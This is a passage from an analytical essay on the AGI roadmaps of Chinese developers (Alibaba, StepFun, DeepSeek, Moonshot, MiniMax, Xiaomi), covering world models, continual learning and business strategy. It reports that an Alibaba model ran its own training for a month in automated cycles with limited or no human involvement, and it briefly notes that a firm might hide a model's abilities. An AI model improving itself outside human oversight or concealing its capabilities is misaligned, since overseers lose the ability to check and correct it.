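At the next Apsara conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu focused mainly on the amount of thinking done by machines rather than on a sequence of stages. In its press release, Alibaba (2026) compared machine thinking with human thinking. Growth from 0.03 times human thinking to 1,000 times is a factor of about 33,000, and machines would then do 99.9 per cent of all thinking, as Wu predicted. Yicai Global instead quoted him as saying that machines' share of total thinking, now less than 3 per cent, could grow tens of thousands of times, but a share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

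It is much less clear what he was counting. The commentator 版面之外 (2026), in *阿里的蒸汽机时代*, pointed out that Alibaba had not published its method and that the figure does not convert directly into tokens. If it did, token use doubling every two to three months, the rate Wu quoted in 2025, would produce the whole increase in 15 doublings, or less than four years, but Wu made no such forecast. Without a unit, the number is a guess about the size of a future market, and nobody could use it to tell whether AI had moved from one stage to the next.

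Alibaba's CEO also sounded more reassuring about people, saying in 联合早报's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026) that machine intelligence is not a substitute for human intelligence and that machines should do the heavy work and leave people time for creativity.

Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) reported that Alibaba was still pursuing artificial superintelligence (ASI) and planned models of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, up to about four times the size of its flagship, to handle longer and more complex tasks. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) described the concrete path to ASI as recursive self-improvement, in which a model would find its own weaknesses, build training data, run experiments and judge the results. This is close to what Wu had called self-iteration a year earlier.

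Alibaba claimed to have begun self-improvement with its flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, which it said worked on its own training for a month in fully automated runs and completed 33 cycles. The model's score on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. Other post-training techniques contributed to the rise, so these figures do not show how much came from self-improvement. Khaleej Times described human involvement in the work as "limited", while 李 reported none.

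Under the 2025 roadmap, this was a partial case of self-learning, without raw data from the physical world. According to 锌产业's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), the model found its weaknesses in internal test logs and user feedback, both records of people using software. If this counts as the start of self-iteration, the third stage began early in the second, and the stages overlap more than Wu suggested in his keynote. Raw physical data also looks less necessary, at least for modest gains. Wu could reply that he required such data for surpassing people, and that a five-point rise does not show the model has done that.

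### The business behind the roadmap

After describing the stages in 2025, Wu made two predictions about computing, both of which favour Alibaba. He expected large models to replace today's operating systems. In his analogy, natural language is the programming language, agents are the software, and context (the material available to a model while it works) is the memory. Anyone could create a program by describing it, so the number of potential developers would grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. Alibaba wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of this world, an open system that others build on.

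He also predicted that the next computer would be a "super AI cloud", a network of enormous data centres that would run the new operating system. Each person might one day rely on the equivalent of 100 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

The two predictions explain how Alibaba can give models away and still hope to profit. Open models attract customers to the cloud, where the company makes its money, according to 陳 in *繞開晶片弱項！蔡崇信曝中國AI優勢靠三張底牌*. According to 陳 in *阿里雲劍指2026*, 70 per cent of the business customers who use a large model through Alibaba's API also buy GPU capacity. The demand for raw data also helps the cloud business, because an AI can learn from a carmaker's vehicles only if the carmaker connects its data. Liu Weiguang, a senior vice-president at Alibaba Cloud, expected AI to force companies to move their scattered data to the cloud.

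Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, introduced a guest column by Afra Wang, a writer on Chinese technology. He thought Wu seemed sincere, but that the market's enthusiasm for Alibaba's cloud growth and spending plans probably best explained the new message. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares had risen 6.3 per cent by late morning on the day of the speech, zhangxinyue reported. Investors heard about superintelligence and higher spending that same morning, so the rise does not show which they liked, but Wu must have known that investors were rewarding companies with ambitious AI plans.

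Schneider's explanation accounts well for the timing of the speech but less well for the spending. Alibaba's plan to spend RMB 380 billion in three years exceeds its total investment in cloud and AI infrastructure over the previous decade, although Schneider noted that this was still small beside the budgets of the big American cloud companies. Spread evenly, the plan comes to about RMB 32 billion a quarter, almost exactly Alibaba's quarterly spending in the first three quarters of 2025. Spending then accelerated. According to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, capital expenditure passed RMB 118 billion in the two quarters to September 2026, or about RMB 59 billion a quarter. Higher prices for chip components account for part of the increase.

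Alibaba also needed outside money to pay for this programme. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports a net cash outflow of RMB 34.5 billion in the September quarter and a US$10 billion share sale, launched in August, to fund computing. A much smaller programme would have been enough if Wu had only wanted a good story for investors.

Still, a firm can build data centres without believing in superintelligence. Revenue from AI cloud and computing grew 53 per cent in that quarter, so the data centres could pay for themselves even if Alibaba never reached the third stage. After the 2025 conference, the research firm Forrester similarly distinguished ASI, which might be a distant goal, from Alibaba's practical approach to the cloud.

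The division that contains the model laboratory and the Qwen applications is a better test of Alibaba's commitment to AI research. It lost RMB 10.5 billion in the quarter on revenue of RMB 4.4 billion, but some of that loss came from running the Qwen app for its users, and Alibaba did not report this cost separately from research. The accounts therefore provide strong evidence that Alibaba is committed to AI, but very little evidence about whether it is committed to Wu's third stage.

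Wu expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which means growth of about 26 per cent a year. The summary above Geopolitechs' translation omits the 2022 baseline; a 2025 baseline would imply 39 per cent a year. In September 2026 he set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. He gave no absolute figure for 2022, so it is unclear whether this target is more ambitious than the earlier projection.

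On 19 November 2026, Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower its long-term computing target and overall investment plan because policies on computing were changing around the world. 饶 also reported his warning that new export controls would affect products and services in 2027. However, Wu expected investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and he kept the goal of more than US$100 billion in annual cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030.

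Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* reports that a day before the call, Alibaba's American-listed shares fell to their lowest level since January 2025, eight months before the keynote. Investors were worried about weak consumer demand in China and about rising spending on AI, which they had applauded in 2025. Alibaba kept building through most of the decline, which is probably the best evidence against the view that it talks about superintelligence only to lift its share price.

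### Why the speech surprised observers

In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, Afra Wang, writing as afraw (2025), gave the fullest account of why the keynote was unusual. She described an AGI "faith gap" among Chinese technologists, who talked about AGI constantly but did not believe in it. Executives preferred to talk about "empowering thousands of industries". Politics had also made them careful. In 2020, after Jack Ma publicly challenged China's regulatory system, Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant lost its chance to list on the stock market, and a campaign against the big internet companies followed. Alibaba largely stopped offering grand visions of the future. Wu spoke in public so rarely that he was known as the most mysterious of the company's eighteen founders.

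Wang's evidence is first-hand but informal. During five weeks in China that summer, she met founders who were waiting for Silicon Valley's next breakthrough so they could chase it. She also saw an "AI" air conditioner that looked like any other, and a smart mirror that checked whether people had applied sunscreen evenly. She thought such products existed partly to satisfy policy directives and funding rules. She may well be right, but these products are weak evidence of what AI researchers believe.

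Yao Shunyu, a principal AI researcher at Tencent and formerly at OpenAI, suggested another reason at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that people in China prefer safer problems, such as pre-training, which others have already shown to be solvable. He said people do not know how to achieve continual learning, which Wu's third stage requires, or whether it is possible. Yao blamed the economic and business environment as well as culture, so by his account someone could believe in AGI and still choose not to risk a company on it.

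State policy also emphasized practical uses of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the "AI Plus" initiative, which is meant to spread AI through the economy and society by 2035. Afra Wang quoted the policy analyst Matt Sheehan, who noted that the guidelines do not cite AGI as the driver of these changes. They contain little about the most advanced models and focus on what roughly present-day AI can do for the Communist Party's economic, social and political goals.

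Wu's roadmap departs from the AI Plus policy only in its third stage. The second stage, in which agents work in logistics, manufacturing and medicine, is close to a commercial version of the policy. Wu opened his Wuzhen speech with AI Plus and said he was confident that China would meet the 2035 target. In the same speech, he moved ASI into the distant future. He may have adjusted his emphasis to the audience. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, came closer still to the official line in March 2026, when he argued that whoever got AI most widely used would win, whether or not they had the strongest model.

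Wang's claim that Alibaba was the first to promote ASI is harder to check, even if start-ups such as Zhipu are excluded. One reader of her essay commented that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek in Hangzhou, had seemed convinced about AGI for some time, but this is a personal impression about AGI rather than ASI, and DeepSeek is also a start-up. Wang may be right about large companies, but she relied on her general knowledge of the industry and did not compare the keynote with earlier speeches by the heads of Alibaba's rivals. She also exaggerated in writing that Wu had devoted the entire speech to ASI, since about half of it concerns operating systems, the cloud and Alibaba's own products.

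## StepFun's stages of modelling the world

Jiang Daxin's roadmap is the oldest of the three and by far the shortest, with one sentence and three examples. He gave it in a panel discussion at Alibaba's Yunqi Conference on 19 September 2024. Asked whether progress towards AGI was speeding up or slowing down, he said it was speeding up and divided the path into "simulating the world, exploring the world, and summarizing the world". The quotation comes from Geopolitechs' English transcript of the panel, *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*.

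Futu's report has "inferring" where the transcript has "summarizing". The Chinese verb 归纳 would explain both, since it can mean to sum up or to reason from particular cases to a general rule. Neither account prints the Chinese, so this is a guess, but finding general rules fits Jiang's example of a model that reasons. The transcript also contains errors, such as a reference to OpenAI's "strawberry-picking model", which is almost certainly o1, code-named Strawberry.

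The transcript calls Jiang's stages "phases" and does not use the word "parallel". But it also records that Jiang said the previous few months had brought breakthroughs in all three, so whichever word he used, he cannot have meant that one stage must finish before the next begins.

### What each stage involves

Jiang named a product for each stage but said little about how a model would learn at that stage. The following example of a robot learning how objects fall is not Jiang's.

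**Simulating the world.** Jiang's example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI had previously used separate models to interpret images, generate pictures and video, and process sound. GPT-4o combined many of these abilities. Such a model learns mainly by imitating data, taking in recordings and producing a likely continuation. The robot's model would train on thousands of clips of people dropping things and learn to predict the next frame. It would fail on cases that the clips do not cover. If every object in the clips lands on a hard floor, the model has little basis for predicting what happens on a trampoline.

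**Exploring the world.** At this stage, the robot would pick up a ball, let go of it and watch the result. Jiang's example was version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a single model that takes in sensor data and outputs control actions. In that example, exploring means acting in the physical world, whether or not the system learns by trial and error, since a driving system can also learn to steer by copying human drivers. Jiang did not connect this stage with reinforcement learning, though it seems the natural method, with a reward each time the robot catches the ball.

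A robot that learns by trial and error needs a clear measure of success. Zhu Jun, chief scientist of the video-generation company Shengshu AI, told the same panel that a reward is easy to define for code or a mathematical proof but ambiguous for driving. Real trials can also be slow and dangerous. Zhu's team once had to tune its four-legged robots manually for each environment. After large-scale training with synthetic data, he said, the robots could handle various terrains with one set of strategies. He gave no figures, but if he is right, better simulation can replace some real trials.

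**Summarising the world.** Jiang's example was o1. In his account, reinforcement learning on top of imitation let it go beyond GPT-4, which could break a problem into steps but followed only one path through them. At this stage the model derives a general rule from a set of observations. Suppose the robot measures a ball's fall as 4.9 cm after a tenth of a second, 19.6 cm after two tenths and 44.1 cm after three. The distances are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9, so the robot can infer that distance grows with the square of time and predict drops it has never tried.

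It could also infer a false rule. A robot that had dropped only stones and leaves might conclude that heavy things always fall faster. To find the mistake, it would have to go back to exploring and drop two balls of the same size but different weights. o1 is therefore a weak example of this stage. Its kind of reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers, and nobody can check an undiscovered law of nature against a known answer. However, Jiang called slow reasoning only a "foundational requirement" for summarising the world, which could be met long before a model reaches that goal.

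When StepFun was 17 months old, Jiang expected reinforcement learning to be expensive. A model that practises against itself can generate unlimited training data, and the computing needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Doubling both therefore quadruples the computing. Jiang was unsure whether models would also have to grow, but he already expected fewer companies to be able to compete.

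### From separate models to a world model

Jiang also described a progression of model types. It starts with models that handle one kind of data, followed by multimodal models such as GPT-4o, then a single model that both understands and generates images and video, and finally a world model.

Understanding here means describing what happens in a video, and generation means producing a video from a description. Language models already do both with text, since the same model reads a question and writes the answer. In 2024 the two were still separate for vision, and Jiang pointed out that even GPT-4o could not generate video. He thought that unifying understanding and generation would lead to a multimodal world model, which could make long videos and serve as the "brain" of a robot. In May 2025 unification was still one of StepFun's three technical priorities. Zhang (2025) reported in *StepAI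 Announces Key AI Model Developments* that the aim was to make generated content meaningful and relevant to its context.

Others have since made progress on this step. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a paper in *Nature* on Emu3, a model that extends next-token prediction to other kinds of data. According to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Emu3 matches the best specialised models at both perception and generation, and its method extends to robots that handle objects. This is good evidence that one model can do both, but such a model is not necessarily a world model.

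Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, define world models as internal simulators that learn the structure and dynamics of an environment. 赵翔 and colleagues (2026), in *基于大模型的世界模型研究综述*, a survey of the field, add that the prediction depends on actions as well as on the current state. In symbols, a world model learns a transition function

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

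where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the action taken then, and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. If the outcome is uncertain, the model learns a probability for each possible next state, *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

For the robot, the state could be the ball's height *h* in metres and its downward speed *v* in metres per second. Suppose the robot is holding the ball still and can either keep holding it or let go. If it holds on, *h* and *v* stay the same. If it lets go, then after each tenth of a second, until the ball lands:

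- the new height is *h* − 0.1*v* − 0.049;
- the new speed is *v* + 0.98.

The robot can apply the function repeatedly to compare the results of several plans before it moves. In practice, it must estimate the height and speed from camera images alone, which is another source of error.

Unlike an ordinary video generator, a world model predicts what will follow from a given action. A program that only continues a clip predicts the next frame from the previous ones, so it doesn't separate how objects behave from what people usually do to them. If people in the training clips nearly always catch the ball, the program will show a catch, which doesn't help predict what happens if a robot stays still. *Towards General World Model with Natural Language Actions and Video States* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which the action is a sentence and the state is a video. This is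 probably close to what Jiang had in mind, since it needs both language and video in one system.

### Why convincing video does not prove an understanding of physics

A generated video of a falling object can look right because the model has learned how falling works, or because its training data included many similar falls. An object takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table 75 cm high. A model that had learned only that dropped things land after 0.4 seconds could make realistic clips of objects falling from kitchen tables, but it would be badly wrong about a fall from a balcony five metres up, which takes about a second. More kitchen clips would not reveal the mistake.

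Errors can also be too small to see in a short clip. Suppose a model has learned that gravity accelerates objects at 9.3 metres per second squared instead of about 9.8. A ball it shows falling will be 2.5 mm out of place after a tenth of a second, which nobody would notice, but 25 cm out after a full second. The error can be even larger if the model feeds each predicted frame into the next prediction, because its mistakes accumulate.

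An Bo, an AI researcher, told the Chinese newspaper 环球时报 that current systems generate short scenes that look very realistic, but that errors build up when a model has to continue for longer. The picture blurs, objects vanish, and events break the laws of physics. He was giving an expert's summary, not reporting a particular experiment, so his account does not show how fast the errors grow.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the start-up World Labs, makes a similar point about space. In an essay that TMTPost's *李飞飞万字长文刷屏* summarises, she and her team divide world models into *renderers*, which produce images for people to look at; *simulators*, which produce the underlying state of a scene; and *planners*, which produce actions. Most text-to-video models are renderers. One of them can generate a perfect drone shot of a city, but the buildings fall apart if the viewer tries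 to move through the streets. World Labs has a commercial interest in this distinction, because its product Marble generates 3D worlds that people can explore. Its founders do not claim to have solved the problem, and in *What Comes After ChatGPT*, Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025) say current world models lack physics.

A better test would change one thing, such as the height of the drop or the robot's action, and compare the prediction with what really happens. Appearance would hardly matter, so a beautiful video with the wrong timing would fail even though a bare list of correct heights would pass. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the underlying question in the title of their survey, *Understanding World or Predicting Future*. A model can predict well in familiar conditions without understanding much, so the test needs unfamiliar ones.

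An imperfect model can still be useful. An Bo mentioned that in February 2026 the driverless-car company Waymo adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model, to generate scenes that cars rarely meet, including a tornado and an elephant on the road. These scenes don't need to be exact as long as the car learns a sensible response, but a robot that has to catch a falling glass has much less room for error.

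### Whether AGI needs more than language and code

Jiang's reason for thinking that AGI must be multimodal was that the physical world is. It contains sights and sounds as well as text, and a model that combines them can simulate it better. His argument might be set out like this:

1. AGI has to cope with the physical world.
2. Some information about that world is in images, sound or other sensor data and not in text.
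3. AGI therefore needs more than text.

The second premise is hard to deny, since nobody writes down exactly where every cup in a kitchen is. SenseTime, a Chinese company that began with computer vision, makes the more general point that language can describe the world but is not the world itself.

The first premise depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI must do most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's definition requires, a text-only system would fail at nursing and plumbing. If it needs human-level ability only in intellectual tasks, language and code might provide most of what it needs. Books contain the law of falling bodies, and a language model can write a short program that applies it more accurately than a video generator is likely to. The language model still lacks a measurement of the particular cup in front of it, but a camera and a separate vision program could supply that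 without a single model that understands and generates everything.

Yang Zhilin, founder of the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, came close to this view on the 2024 panel. He said that models progress vertically by becoming more intelligent, and horizontally as new kinds of data let them do more tasks. On this account, vision makes a model more widely useful but not necessarily more intelligent. He thought the last major problem before AGI was probably reinforcement learning in open, real environments. Zhipu's ladder of August 2026 also has no step for vision or movement, although Tang Jie counts poor sensory integration among the weaknesses of today's models.

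Jiang's argument is therefore strong for robots and cars, but much weaker for a system that does mathematics or runs an office. StepFun's conviction adds little support, because a company with good video and audio models benefits from saying that AGI needs them, whether or not that is true. Ben Jiang of the South China Morning Post described StepFun's focus on multimodal models as a way to stand out from the competition.

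### Three predictions about agents

On 12 September 2025, a year after the panel, Jiang predicted that agents would work for longer without human help, move from the digital world into the physical one, and go from "experience-based learning" to self-evolution. He used "experience" to mean data that people had already produced. The first prediction is the easiest to check, because anyone can time how long an agent works before it needs a person. But TMTPost's report gives no number of hours or date for it, so almost any improvement would count as a success.

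The move into the physical world restates his exploring stage, but self-evolution goes further than anything he had said in 2024. According to GMT8 Press' *Jiang Daxin, a stepping star, said* (2025), he argued that human data is limited and biased, so an AI relying on it alone cannot surpass human intelligence, and that agents would have to learn from their own interactions with the environment. Eddie Wu made a similar argument for raw data twelve days later.

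Bias is the more serious of Jiang's two complaints about human data, because combining many opinions does not remove a mistake that most people share. If nine people in ten believe that a heavy ball falls much faster than a light one of the same size, asking another million people will not correct the mistake, but dropping two balls from a balcony will. Still, "cannot surpass" is too strong as a general claim, because people are not biased about everything.

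Jiang's prediction does not solve the separate problem of training an agent to turn its experience into lasting improvement. He also does not seem to have been describing something that already existed. *From Predict to Evolve*, an online summary of a paper that grades world models by level, reports that virtually no system has reached the highest level, "evolution", in any field. The paper may use the word differently from Jiang, so the two are only loosely comparable.

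### What StepFun has built

StepFun's early releases fit the route through model types fairly well. It previewed Step-2, its large language model, in March 2024 and released it in full that July. In February 2025 it published Step-Video-T2V, which generates video from text, and Step-Audio, a voice model, for anyone to download. Models for image editing and 3D content followed by May. In *如何引入多模态大模型，丰富你的产品体验*, presented at a developer event in September 2025, 白宦成 (2025) counted 27 models in 14 months. He managed StepFun's developer platform and was introducing the company, so he had reason to count generously. The press was still using a figure of 22 in January 2026, but that figure dates from May 2025 or earlier and was probably out of date.

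Most of these were separate models for separate jobs. The clearest exception is Step-Audio, which the same slides describe as combining understanding and generation of sound. StepFun had therefore applied the idea to speech before solving the vision problem that Jiang had called unresolved. Wikipedia's *StepFun* dates the next main model, Step 3, to July 2025.

By then the company was already turning towards devices. At its first open day, in February 2025, Jiang said that agents on smart devices would be the main application of large models. 青山 (2025) reported in *阶跃星辰姜大昕:智能终端Agent将开启AI新纪元* that he thought such agents needed multimodal ability to perceive the user's surroundings and slow thinking to handle complex tasks. One demonstration was a financial agent that read the news, found the stocks it affected and wrote a report. Besides its work with Geely and OPPO, StepFun planned to work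 with the Shanghai company Zhiyuan (AgiBot in English) to put agents into robots.

The phone StepFun released in October 2026 continues this plan. Jiang said in 2025 that phones and AI glasses were critical for collecting information about a user's environment, which would help the models understand context better. With its own phone, StepFun no longer depends entirely on other manufacturers for that information, although it needs users' permission to collect it.

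A phone is a limited way to explore the world. It can take in images and sound, but it acts mostly on software, so it cannot drop a ball to test what happens. Cars and robots can act physically, but StepFun relies largely on partners to build them. Its products are good evidence that it took perception and devices seriously, but weaker evidence of progress in exploring the world. They offer the least support for the last stage, because a financial agent that sums up the news summarises the world only in the everyday sense of the word.

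## Statements on AGI by other Chinese developers

Detailed roadmaps like Zhipu's and Alibaba's are not typical of well-known Chinese developers. MiniMax has a five-level scale that closely follows OpenAI's. The founder of DeepSeek has described a sequence of steps, but only in a private meeting. The head of Moonshot AI doubts that AGI is a point anyone reaches, while a Xiaomi researcher has said that it is already here.

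### DeepSeek puts learning before robots

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by a hedge fund, became famous in early 2025 for its cheap reasoning model R1. It seldom makes public statements. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not attend the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 and sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, instead. According to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025), Chen said that AGI had been the company's fundamental goal from the beginning.

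A fuller account comes from an apparent transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors, which spread online in July 2026. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript and that DeepSeek had not answered a request for comment. National Business Daily obtained a record of the meeting, which it dated to May, and said that an institution involved in the investment had verified it. But DeepSeek had not officially confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). Fan and Li's sources said that Liang suspended a second funding round partly out of frustration over the online reports. On balance, the transcript is probably genuine, though Liang might have been just as frustrated by a forgery.

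TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) reports that Liang describes a path from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, to agents, then continual learning and eventually embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a body such as a robot's. Chain-of-thought reasoning and agents already exist. Continual learning would let a model learn from experience, whereas users now generally have to supply the relevant context again for each task. A new accountant, for example, might learn in her first week that one client always sends its receipts late, but a current model needs that fact in its instructions every time. A file of notes can store the fact, but it is a poor substitute for the judgement the accountant gains from her first hundred cases.

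Continual learning is an odd item in this list because nobody knows how to achieve it. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors to think of learning as a problem to solve rather than a technology like agents, and admitted that his team did not yet know how to solve it. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an investor asked when a breakthrough would come, and Liang replied that few people were working on it and that it needed research.

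Alibaba's Eddie Wu wants raw physical data and StepFun's Jiang Daxin wants a multimodal world model, but DeepSeek's Liang called world models "irrelevant" to higher levels of intelligence, according to ChinaTalk. He expects AI research to reach "self-iteration" first and the resulting systems to then solve embodied intelligence. This may be why DeepSeek prioritizes coding agents, which TechNode reports could improve the company's own research as well as its products.

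His order makes sense if the hard part of robotics is finding the right learning method, since an AI could do much of that work on a computer. Someone would still have to test the results on real robots. If an AI proposed 1,000 ways to grip a wet glass, and each needed 50 trials of 20 seconds, one robot would take about 12 days to test them all, but 100 robots would take less than three hours. Physical testing is therefore a modest obstacle for a task this quick, but a larger one for a battery test that takes ten years.

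Neither TechNode nor ChinaTalk reports a definition of AGI from the meeting. According to ChinaTalk, Liang's thesis is that automated learning inevitably causes generalised intelligence. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a spam filter that updates itself every night keeps learning but will only ever sort email. Continual learning may be necessary for AGI, but a system also needs to apply what it learns in one field to others.

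DeepSeek has a research priority and a rough order of work. Liang avoided committing to particular subfields but was more definite about what to leave out. The company gives low priority to world models and to generating video and 3D content, though it will still develop multimodal abilities for its products.

### Moonshot AI and the case against a fixed order

In a February 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, Moonshot AI founder Yang Zhilin sorted the technical problems on the way to AGI into levels and proposed AI's self-evolution as an answer to the scarcity of data. His levels rank problems for researchers to solve, whereas OpenAI's classify AI systems.

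Yang Zhilin described AGI differently in a later interview about Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a newsletter summary, quotes him as saying that "AGI may be a direction" and perhaps not a step climbed overnight. As evidence, he said that models already beat 99 per cent of people in some mathematics and programming contests, although they succeed in one field at a time. He also compared AI to the steam engine, whose mechanical breakthrough came quickly, but the economy took a century to reorganise around it.

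Yang also said that reasoning and the ability to act as an agent come from separate technical paths. A pure reasoning model is like a brain in a fish tank, with no connection to the outside world. It improves by thinking for longer before it answers. An agent improves by acting, seeing what happens and acting again. He cited Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic, as a system whose reasoning was "not very high" but which performed very well as an agent. (The newsletter's translation is rough, and in this quotation it calls the model "Cloud".)

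The newsletter does not show Yang applying this to anyone's numbered levels, but it is a serious objection to those of OpenAI and Zhipu, which both put reasoning at level 2 and agents or tool use at level 3. Set out in full, the objection runs:

1. If the levels must come in order, a model needs strong reasoning before it can be a strong agent.
2. Developers can train the two abilities separately.
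3. Claude was a strong agent even though other models reasoned better.
4. The levels therefore need not come in order.

The second premise is plausible because feedback can replace some reasoning. Suppose a model finds the right repair for a faulty program only 30 per cent of the time, but can run a reliable test after each attempt. If its attempts are independent, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding within ten tries. A model that reasons better, and is right 80 per cent of the time, will do worse if it can't test its answer. The advantage of testing disappears when mistakes do serious harm, as when an agent sends a customer the wrong contract and can't just try again.

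The third premise supports the conclusion less well than it seems to, because Claude may have reasoned less well than its rivals and still have been good enough for level 2. If level 2 required a score of 70 on some reasoning test, a model that scored 80 could be a better agent than one that scored 95, and both would have passed level 2 before becoming good agents. To refute the order of the levels, Yang would need a good agent that scored below 70.

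Yang's example shows that a company can work on agents before it has built the best reasoner, which matters a great deal to a company deciding what to research. It does not show that agents can do without reasoning. Some is probably necessary, because an agent that cannot work out why a test failed will learn little from the failure. The more general claim, that abilities arrive unevenly, is harder to reconcile with a ladder of levels. A model can be superhuman in programming contests and poor at office work, so a single number for the whole model will hide one or the other.

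Yang said he hoped the mountain he was climbing had no end. A drawback of treating AGI as a direction in this way is that no result could prove the view wrong. The view also fits awkwardly with his statement on the 2024 panel with Jiang that reinforcement learning in open environments was probably the last major problem before AGI, which implies that AGI can be reached. He may have changed his mind or spoken loosely on one of the two occasions.

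Yang called the shortage of good training data an objective fact. Moonshot responded partly by getting more out of the data it had. It replaced Adam, the usual optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), with Muon. Yang said that this doubled what a model learned from each piece of data, so 30 trillion tokens would be as useful as 60 trillion with Adam. That is a large gain, but a company cannot repeat it by using Muon again. Moonshot also shifted computing towards reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own examples. Yang wanted the result to be a general agent, and he compared coding to the fingertips of a hand.

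### MiniMax and the generalised Turing test

MiniMax defines AGI as "an agent capable of passing generalized Turing Tests", according to a talk at the 2026 Shanghai Forum by Xue (2026), a vice-president of the company. He said the company's definition dated from its founding in early 2022. The forum's text is based on a recording that Xue did not review, and it contains errors, such as "financial model" where he almost certainly said "foundation model".

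The ordinary Turing test takes place in writing. Xue's version covers all the ways people interact, which he divided into language, visual content and sound. A system would need all three to pass for human, so MiniMax built a language model, a video model and an audio model. Xue was describing the company's history four years later, so the definition may have become neater in hindsight, but the three models follow naturally from it.

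Combining three models does not automatically produce one agent. If someone on a video call holds up a burnt cake and says "Well, that went perfectly," a model that receives only a transcript from another model may offer congratulations. To respond like a person, the system has to connect the tone of voice with the picture. Jiang wanted to solve this kind of problem at StepFun with a single model for understanding and generation. MiniMax's definition requires the same ability but does not specify whether it should come from one model or several.

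Xue also outlined a roadmap, saying that MiniMax had foreseen a gradual development from L1 to L5. These are OpenAI's five levels with small changes of wording. L3 is still the agent and L4 the innovator, while a model at L5 can act as a "group CEO". He dated L1 to the launch of ChatGPT and L2 (reasoning) to 2025. He thought models were quickly approaching L3 in many fields, with coding the closest.

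He did not say where AGI falls on the ladder, which measures something different from the definition. Most people never invent anything important or run a large organisation, so a system could pass for human without reaching L4. A system at L5 might fail the test because it answered too quickly or knew too much. A company that aimed only at the test would have a reason to hide some of its model's abilities.

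Another difficulty is that Xue associated self-improvement with L4, but his account implies that it began below L3. He said that the first thing an L4 model would do is take part in developing the next model, which would make progress feed on itself. Yet he also said that coding had passed this "self-recursive" threshold around the end of 2025, while he described coding as only close to L3. He could answer that writing code for researchers is different from having new research ideas, and that only the second belongs to L4. In that case, the feedback would begin gradually, before L4.

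He expected the same effect to reach office work, such as making presentations, within one or two years, if the material a model needs is online. Xue said that MiniMax's mission was to share the benefits of AI with everyone, and he rejected the aim of becoming "a super-intelligent machine". MiniMax's plan has no equivalent of Wu's third stage, although a model that helped to build better versions of itself might well become superintelligent whether or not MiniMax intended it.

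### Xiaomi and the claim that AGI has arrived

In March 2026 Luo Fuli, a researcher at the phone and car maker Xiaomi, claimed that AGI had been achieved and that self-evolution comes next. Because she places self-evolution after AGI, her definition of AGI must judge a model by what it can do now, without requiring that it can improve itself.

Zhang Peng of Zhipu defines AGI as average human performance across many abilities. The best models of early 2026 arguably met that standard for work at a computer, since they wrote programs and answered questions better than most people. The argument is weaker for jobs that last months, in which an average employee remembers what went wrong last time. No model met OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most paid work.

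Luo and Liang therefore appear to disagree about how far AI has come, but much of the disagreement may be about the definition of AGI. Liang considers the ability to keep learning a step towards AGI, so a model without it is not yet AGI. Luo places self-evolution after AGI. They could agree about everything a particular model can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Her sequence resembles Wu's, in which self-iteration follows AGI, but Wu said in November 2025 that the industry had barely begun the transition to AGI. She makes a claim about the present and names one next step, which is too little to call a roadmap. She does identify self-evolution as a research priority, a topic also discussed at the January 2026 AGI-Next roundtable.

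### What a company gains and loses by publishing no stages

A company without published stages can change direction without explaining why, which matters most to a laboratory that does not know how to solve its main problem. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that DeepSeek tries to limit mandatory tasks to half of its employees' working time and lets researchers choose their own projects for the rest. If one of those projects produced a new learning method, DeepSeek could move people to it at once. Zhipu could do the same, but readers would compare the change with its published ladder, as they can already compare the ladder's successive versions.

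A developer that publishes no numbered AGI levels also avoids the temptation to announce that its model has reached the next one. Such announcements are tempting because "level 4" makes a better headline than a list of what a model can do.

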